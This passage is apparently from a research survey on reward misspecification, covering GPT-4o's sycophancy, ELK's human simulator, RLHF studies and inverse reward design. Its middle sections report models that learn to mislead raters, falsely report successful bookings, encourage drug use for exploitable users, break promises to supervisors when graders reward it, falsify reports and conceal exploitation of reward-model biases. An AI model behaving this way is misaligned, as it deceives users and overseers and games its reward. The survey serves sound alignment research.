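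Suppose someone watches 10 videos a day, each worth 0.4 to them on reflection, for a total of 4. The platform could double the number to 20 by making the videos better, so that each is worth 0.5 and the total is 10. It could also reach 20 by ending every video on a cliffhanger, which might lower the value of each to 0.1 and the total to 2. The viewing figures are the same in both cases, so training on them doesn't favor the better videos.

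Watching another video and later regretting it differs from giving a mistaken rating, because the person did want to watch the video at the time. Engagement data cannot settle whether that want or the later regret should count, because that is a question about values. But if someone regularly regrets the time they spend watching, that is a reason not to treat their viewing as a complete record of what they want. A rating can have the same weakness if the person gives it right after reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

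### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

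OpenAI published two explanations within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

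Adding a useful signal can have this effect if the signal gets too much weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an accurate answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs ratings score the flattering answer 0.41 higher. A weighted average of the two favours the flattering answer once the thumbs ratings have more than about 42% of the weight. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights, and the same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

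OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs ratings, which the new reward also used. A larger trial would have estimated users' approval more precisely, but with the same bias.

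The GPT-4o case also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more biased towards agreement when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. If the prompt contains a mistaken belief, its writer may hold that belief, while an independent rater often will not. The case does not test the conjecture, because OpenAI made several changes at once and reported no comparison with independent raters.

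Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials looked good, to give more weight to expert testers, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

Most of these measures aim to catch a bad model before release. The earlier account also included a plan to change the feedback by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would reduce the influence of momentary approval, but long-term satisfaction is also a proxy. A user who never discovers that flattering advice was wrong may stay satisfied with it.

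## Systems that influence or aim at their raters

Raters' biases can distort a reward even if the system knows nothing about its raters. A system can also win approval by changing what raters believe, or by working out what they reward and aiming at that.

Suppose a rater has ten minutes to judge a program. The program might win approval because it is long and the rater takes length as a sign of care. That exploits a weakness the rater already had, and any long program would benefit from it. A persuasive but false explanation of why the program works may instead change the rater's judgement, by stopping them from noticing a bug they would otherwise have found. As with deceptive inflation, neither case requires the system to represent a rater, because training strengthens whatever wins approval.

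Reward-seeking does require such a representation. A reward-seeking system has beliefs about what the grader rewards, and its behaviour changes when those beliefs change.

Developers can measure a fixed weakness in raters' judgement once and correct for it. If the system's outputs change that judgement, an error rate measured before training will be too low afterwards. If the system is reward-seeking, improving the grader may improve the system's behaviour only where it expects that grader to score its output.

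### The human simulator

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it often produces the behaviour people want. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera kept showing it. To predict that video, the AI must represent the tampering somewhere.

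The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the network, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply the answers in simple cases where they are sure what happened. Researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases too complicated for people to follow.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator puts what the AI has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

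| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody took the diamond | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The human simulator and the direct translator differ only in the last row, and people can't label such cases correctly because the video fools them. Suppose people also mislabel 20 of 1,000 training questions. A perfect human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator only 980, so training favours the simulator.

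The same reasoning applies to any system trained on rewards. Whenever the grader rewards what people intend, a system that pursues their intent acts the same way as one that pursues the grader's approval, so both earn the same reward.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, and they thought it was not obvious which reporter the training would produce. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the human simulator is likely, but good answers in training are no evidence against it. Ruling it out has proved difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the AI's internal state. In ARC's counterexample, a reporter uses that state only as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video,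 so its answers are sensitive to the state but no more honest.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model can make people worse at judging its output. In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two different reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general comparisons of chatbot replies. In the other task, a second model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the way people had checked programs in a pilot study.

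The researchers then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
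| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the wrong programs now tended to pass the raters' tests, and their code was more tangled and harder to check by reading. In the passage task, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing and the arguments more consistent.

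In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious criticism of this experiment. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all. A policy trained under these conditions can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

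Chandna and colleagues reran the passage task with the general reward. Using the original setup, they also found that the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then switched to a newer model with room for the whole passage, let it reason before answering, and gave the passage to the reward model as well. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain the original reward hacking.

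The critics did not repeat the parts of the study that used human raters, the task-specific reward or the programming task. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off, but they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on that task. That version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that real raters also lack the time to check long documents and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

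This defence is reasonable for the reward model but weaker for the policy, since a developer would normally let a model see the passage it has to answer questions about. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF can make people worse at judging when neither the policy nor the reward model can find the truth, but much weaker evidence about the effects of RLHF done well.

### Training on users' approval

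In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a system rewarded by the people it talks to. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation.

When a booking tool failed, users tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations about political questions it learned to agree with extreme views, and in therapy-like conversations it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement. In a fourth setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug, and rated the assistant more highly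 later in the conversation if they did it. The assistant learned to influence its raters by leaving out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

They then made the therapy-like setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and encouraged only them. A simplified calculation shows why training would favour this. Suppose the 2% approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice:

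- Good advice for everyone wins approval 98% of the time.
- Encouragement for everyone wins approval 2% of the time.
- Encouragement for the 2% and good advice for everyone else wins approval every time.

Average approval rises by only two points, and a tester who samples conversations at random will see good advice in 98% of them. The model trained with such users making up 2% of the total scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

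Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the trained model replaced false reports of success with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

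The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers chose how these users would respond, so the results show what training does with exploitable feedback, but not how common such feedback is. Paid raters should be harder to target individually, because the model usually has no information about who they are.

It is also unclear whether the model was trying to get high ratings. When the researchers asked it to reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That might have been a sincere error or a rationalisation that training had made more likely, and the written reasoning could not show which.

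### Measuring reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues change what a model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This avoids relying on what the model writes about its reasons. It also accounts for Turner's objection, since a model that earns high rewards without representing its grader should not respond to the change.

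The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model cannot simply imitate one. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

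A model that believes the grader rewards double quotation marks in code might also infer that users like them, and use them for the users' sake. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model on opposite beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. If the copies write different code, each following its own grader, then the grader has more influence than the leadership. The size of the difference is

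gap = logit(rate when the grader rewards the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader rewards the opposite)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method generally identified whom each version had been trained to please, although the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, its average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the original model. The same comparison for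 another model, Kimi K2.5, gave 15 points against 2.

The main experiment used four successive checkpoints, or saved copies, from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the rival was the users, the leadership or European Union law. Gaps between pairs of these rivals changed little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

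The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then faces a choice between keeping its promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap |
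|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it was trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Training on them showed that its promise-breaking depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and that it would usually be honest if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern, with a small difference at the earlier checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

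Because the checkpoints had no safety training, these rates don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released. The trend also comes from a single training run and was weaker or uncertain on some sets of tasks. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, unlike the long projects where reward-seeking would matter most. Højmark and colleagues tested only a few possible influences on the model, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, might influence it more than the grader does.

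The documents about the grader may also have been more believable than those about its rivals. That could bias the size of a gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew between checkpoints. Fine-tuning might have changed more than the intended beliefs, and models did not always recall the documents during a task. The researchers needed many attempts to get the method working, so if they found no reward-seeking in a new model, poor documents might be the reason. A future model might also notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

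Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 had internal activity associated with awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

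### Permission to take the shortcut

A flawed reward can conflict with the request. For example, developers may ask for a working program but also reward one that merely passes the tests. A model that learns to cheat in this way may also learn, more generally, that requests don't matter if something else scores better. Inoculation prompting removes the conflict by explicitly requesting or permitting the shortcut in the training prompt. Developers drop that instruction when they use the model.

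In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with four kinds of flawed training data: programs that worked only on the visible test, restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, praise for users who were always right, and abusive replies from Reddit. In each case, suitable instructions made the unwanted behaviour rarer under normal prompts, and the model kept most of the useful skill. With two of the four instructions tried for the coding data, a model trained entirely on cheating solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

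Instructions that more strongly produced the behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. A plausible reason is that these instructions leave the model less to learn. If the instruction already makes the shortcut 80% likely, the loss on an example that uses it is 0.22, compared with 3.0 if the shortcut is only 5% likely, so training changes the model less. But the method was sensitive to small changes in wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Developers also have to know in advance which shortcut to name.

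Some prompts may still bring back the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a concurrent paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back broad misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some harmless system prompts could too.

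Wichers and colleagues tested the method only in training on fixed examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Telling them during training that cheating was acceptable prevented the sabotage and harmful reasoning more reliably than the study's other remedies, though the models still cheated. A 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the instruction.

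Jose and Stastny's own September 2026 experiment did find a benefit from inoculation prompting. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned when trained without an inoculation prompt, but those trained with one scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

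The researchers then tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the idea in debates and approved of its own cheating. Yet after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

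Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad assistant. In support of this, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model adopt those views once it learned to cheat.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026) reports more success with training in advance. After fine-tuning on risky advice, models with this earlier training gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time, compared with 49% for models without it. An inoculation prompt still worked better. The two studies used different training methods and different kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't directly contradict each other.

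Jose and Stastny's result also gives reason for caution about the method of Højmark and colleagues, which relies on invented documents too, because a model can express a belief without the belief having the expected effect on later training. But Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after the documents, with no further reinforcement learning, and the models did act differently.

### Two uses for a model of the rater

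A system that corrects for raters' mistakes, like the learner in the work of Lang and colleagues, needs some model of how raters make them. The same knowledge would help another system choose which failures to hide. If tired raters prefer soothing answers, a system can use this to give less weight to ratings from the end of a shift, or to write more soothingly for tired raters.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits known biases in reward models and conceals that it is doing so. They trained it to do this so that others could practise detecting such behaviour. The model is therefore not evidence of how often the behaviour arises by accident.

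A system that knew nothing about its raters would be less dangerous, but it would have to treat their mistaken feedback as correct. A more accurate model of the raters makes the system better both at working out what they meant and at pleasing them. Trying to do what raters meant and trying to please them lead to the same behaviour as long as the raters are right, so developers have to find out what the system does when it expects a rater to be wrong.

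## Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design uses a model of the person who wrote a reward function by hand to work out what that person meant. The model mainly addresses the designer's failure to foresee situations that the system later meets. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Alice, an engineer whose robot must navigate to a target. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment, the robot comes across lava. Her reward function still assigns lava a value, but that value is an accident of how she wrote the function, and a robot that takes it literally may drive into the lava.

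"Inverse Reward Design" proposes treating the reward Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants, and interpreting it in light of the environments she had in mind. She tested the robot on maps without lava, where a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Her choice of a reward that ignores lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

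Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto formulated the original reward design problem in 2009. In their formulation, a designer has a fitness function, which measures how well an agent does, and has to choose a reward function for the agent to learn from. They observed that an agent with limited abilities may do better learning from a different reward than from the fitness function itself.

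Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer with limited abilities instead. In their version, a reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly
- a training environment, which is a Markov decision process without its reward function
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when an agent pursues a given proxy in a given environment

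The designer tries to pick a proxy reward that leads the agent to earn a high true reward in the training environment. In the inverse problem, the robot is given the chosen proxy, the training environment, the available proxies, the agent model and a set of candidates for the true reward. It has to infer how probable each candidate is.

### From the proxy to a posterior

The key assumption is that designers tend to pick proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment. To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is something we can count along a trajectory, such as steps or cells of grass, and its weight is the reward for each one counted. If w is the list of weights and φ the list of counts, the reward is w·φ, the sum of each count times its weight. They then derive the likelihood in three steps.

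1. The designer expects the agent to be nearly optimal for the proxy, so the probability of each trajectory is proportional to exp(proxy reward). Averaging the counts over these trajectories gives φ(proxy), a summary of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training.
2. If the true weights are w, the expected true reward of that behaviour is w·φ(proxy).
3. A perfect designer would pick the proxy for which this number is highest. A fallible one follows the Boltzmann model, with whole reward functions as the options:

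P(proxy | w) = exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

Here β sets how good the designer is at designing rewards. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of the numerator over every proxy that the designer could have written, and ensures that the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(proxy)) / Z(w)

The weights the designer wrote affect the posterior only through φ(proxy), so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training lead to the same conclusion about the true reward.

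Suppose the training map has a six-step route along dirt and a four-step route that crosses two cells of grass. Each step gives a reward of −1. The true weight on a cell of grass is either 0 or −3, and the robot initially treats the two values as equally likely. Alice's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. Half of the proxies she could have written would do the same, and the other half would send it over the grass. β is 1.

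| True weight on grass | True reward of the dirt route | True reward of the grass route | Chance that Alice picks a dirt-route proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% |
| −3 | −6 | −10 | 98% |

The posterior probability that Alice dislikes grass is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%. All of this evidence comes from Z(w). The dirt route is worth −6 under both candidates, so the numerators are the same. The candidates differ only in how well Alice could have done with another proxy. If she had not minded grass, she could easily have written a better proxy.

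If the reward also has a weight for lava, changing it affects neither the numerator nor Z(w), because neither route crosses lava. The robot's posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior, however good Alice is at designing rewards.

### Two approximations

Z(w) was easy to calculate because there were only two routes. In general, the designer could have written infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each would produce. It also has to recompute the sum for every candidate w.

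The first approximation draws a limited sample of proxies, plans with each, and adds up the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped.

The second approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies. It replaces Z(w) with the sum of exp(w·φ) over all trajectories in the training environment, raised to the power β. This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in training if it followed the proxy, then infers the true reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better the robot assumes the designer to be, the more demonstrations it counts. In the grass example, one demonstration gives the same 89% as before, and five raise the probability to more than 99.99%.

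### Deciding whether to cross the lava

The robot also needs a way to choose actions given its posterior. Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1 and the robot can take a direct path of three steps, which crosses one cell of lava, or a detour of seven steps. The true weight on lava is either 0 or −10. The training maps had no lava, so the robot's posterior over this weight is the same as its prior.

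| How the robot plans | Direct path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the proxy literally (lava weight 0) | −3 | −7 | Crosses the lava |
| Averages, with a 50% chance that the weight is −10 | −8 | −7 | Detours |
| Averages, with a 10% chance that the weight is −10 | −4 | −7 | Crosses the lava |
| Assumes the worst case | −13 | −7 | Detours |

A robot that maximises the average reward detours only if it puts the probability of the harmful weight above 40%. Since Alice's proxy provides no information about lava, its choice depends entirely on the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging also discards the uncertainty, because it is equivalent to planning with a single reward, here one with a lava weight of −5 or −1.

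"Inverse Reward Design" uses worst-case planning instead. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The sample has to be large enough to include a reward function that penalizes the danger. If such functions have a total probability of 10%, a sample of 20 will miss them about one time in eight.

The robot can take the worst case over a whole trajectory or separately at each step. Over a whole trajectory, it has to evaluate every cell with the same sampled reward, so one sample would have to capture the worst case for every type of terrain. If it takes the worst case at each step, it can use one sample for lava and another for grass. This second method is more conservative, and it worked much more reliably in the paper's tests.

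A robot that plans for the worst case avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose the unfamiliar cell might be worth +10 or −10. The direct path is then worth either 7 or −13, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth −7, even if the cell contains gold.

Another problem is that the robot's choice depends on where zero is set. In the lava example, suppose we measure every path relative to the direct one, which then always scores 0. The detour scores −4 if lava is harmless and 6 if it is harmful. Its worst case is below 0, so the robot crosses the lava. If we measure relative to the detour instead, the direct path scores 4 or −6, and the robot takes the detour. A robot that averages over the two possibilities would make the same choice with either reference point.

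Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Fixing the value of the initial state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Using the average feature counts from training makes the robot imitate its training behaviour. The third option adjusts for the total reward available from other trajectories. Using the training feature counts worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

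### The Lavaland experiments

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves up, down, left or right towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the proxy fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer never considered the weight on the lava indicator |
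| Reward hacking | Two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with a different distribution for each terrain | The designer fitted a linear reward to examples of the other three terrains |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier that labels each cell as grass, dirt or target | The classifier has no label for lava |

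In the reward-hacking condition, the two sensors always agreed during training, so a proxy that relied on either one would have produced the same behaviour. The robot's inference therefore left open which sensor mattered, and worst-case planning sent it to a target that both sensors recognised.

In the last two conditions, the intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot had no indicator for lava, but many rewards that fitted the training behaviour gave low scores to observations like those from lava, so the cautious robot avoided lava.

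The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. When the robot had terrain indicators, inverse reward design with worst-case planning did much better than following the proxy literally, and the results with raw observations were similar. All the methods did considerably worse with classifier features. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target, which attracted the robot that followed the proxy literally. Inference also became harder because classification transforms the observations non-linearly, and the robot had to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

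These experiments show that the inference can detect a gap in a reward and that a cautious planner can then avoid the danger. They don't show how much the caution hinders the robot's task, since a robot that never moved would also have avoided all the lava. The researchers also chose their planning method after comparing several options on the first two conditions, which may have inflated the results there. They supplied the proxies themselves instead of getting them from a real designer, and chose them at random in the first two conditions, so the experiments did not test whether designers behave as the model assumes.

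Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The robot has to solve many planning problems, which was feasible on a small grid but would take much more computation in a complex environment. The true reward also has to be close to one of the candidates, all of which are linear. If the robot observed each terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. The model also treats a designer's errors as independent and unsystematic. If designers tend to make the same kind of mistake, the robot will misread their intent.

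### How people design rewards

Evidence about real designers supports the basic idea better than it supports the error model. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues report that 92% of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight publications whose authors described their process. These authors wrote a linear reward, trained a system, looked at what it did and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. This process produces a reward that has passed a test in particular environments, which is how inverse reward design interprets it.

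Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task came from Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as much time as possible not hungry. Each participant set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Rewarding the agent whenever it was not hungry would have been enough, but 97% of participants added something to that reward.

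Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the right optimal policy when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, since many rewards were right in some environments and wrong in others. However, the food and water were placed in random corners each time a participant trained an agent, so some participants had probably seen the harder layouts and still submitted a reward that failed there. The method would wrongly treat such a reward as good evidence about those layouts.

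The mistakes also had a pattern: in 83% of sessions, participants set the rewards by ranking how good each state was, without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent earns 0.3 for almost every step there, while a trip to the food risks a run of steps at −1.

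A robot using inverse reward design would look at the behaviour this reward produces and infer that the participant probably wanted an agent that drinks all day. If the robot assumed instead that designers rank states, it would interpret the same four numbers quite differently and more accurately. It therefore needs a model of what kind of mistakes a designer makes, but β describes only how many mistakes they make.

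Booth and colleagues also found that people tune rewards to a particular learning algorithm. Of 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, the discarded reward led to a total score of 138,092 with one algorithm, and the submitted reward to 1,031. To infer what behaviour a designer saw and approved, the robot therefore needs an agent model that matches the designer's algorithm and its settings.

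### Designers who misunderstand the environment

A designer can also be wrong about how the world works. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer confuses the two switches and rewards the agent for pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state. Any reward that gets the agent to the safe state would look wrong to the designer. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that no single true reward fits both the environment the designer imagines and the real one, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design. They propose instead to infer which states the designer expects the agent to reach or avoid, since these expectations hold in both environments.

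The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. In the paper's formalism, a reward depends on a state and the action taken there, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state. If the designer could reward arrival at the safe state directly, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. Inverse reward design can also treat the training environment as what the designer believes it to be, but the robot would then have to know about the designer's misconception, which is a demanding assumption.

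Mechergui and Sreedharan compared the two approaches on grid tasks in which the designer had false beliefs about the map. Their own method, which asked a simulated designer about particular states, needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and never violated an expectation. Their version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. However, that version did not compute a posterior and could not ask questions, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the value of asking than about the original method.

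### One reward for each environment

Inverse reward design can also make a designer's work easier. Suppose a robot has to keep away from a vase. In one room, any penalty between 1 and 3 produces the right behaviour, and in another, any penalty between 2 and 5 does. A designer who needs one penalty for both rooms has to find a number between 2 and 3, and may repeatedly fix the behaviour in one room only to break it in the other. It would be easier to choose a penalty for each room separately. If the designer picks 1.5 for the first and 4.8 for the second, neither number works in both rooms, nor does their average of 3.15. But if each number produces the right behaviour in its own room, the true penalty must be between 2 and 3.

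*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) presents a method in which the designer writes one proxy reward for each environment. The robot treats the proxies as independent evidence about the true reward, so it multiplies their likelihoods to get a posterior. It then plans with the average reward under that posterior rather than the worst case.

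They tested the method with 30 people recruited online, who used sliders to set the rewards for a grid world, and another 60, who did the same for a robot arm moving around a person, a vase and a table. Each participant used both the new method and the usual one, and the grid study had five environments. On average, writing separate rewards took 51% less time than writing a single reward for all the environments. It also led to 70% less regret in new environments, and participants rated it much easier to use.

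Some of this advantage could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. This reduced regret in the grid world, which is evidence that the method helps with rewards written by real people, although the separate rewards still did better.

Further experiments on the grid showed that dividing the task helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem, and with only two, the trade-offs were easy whether or not the task was divided. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. The main weakness of the experiments is that participants were shown the path they were supposed to produce. They had to translate a known intention into numbers, whereas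 real designers may also be unsure what they want.

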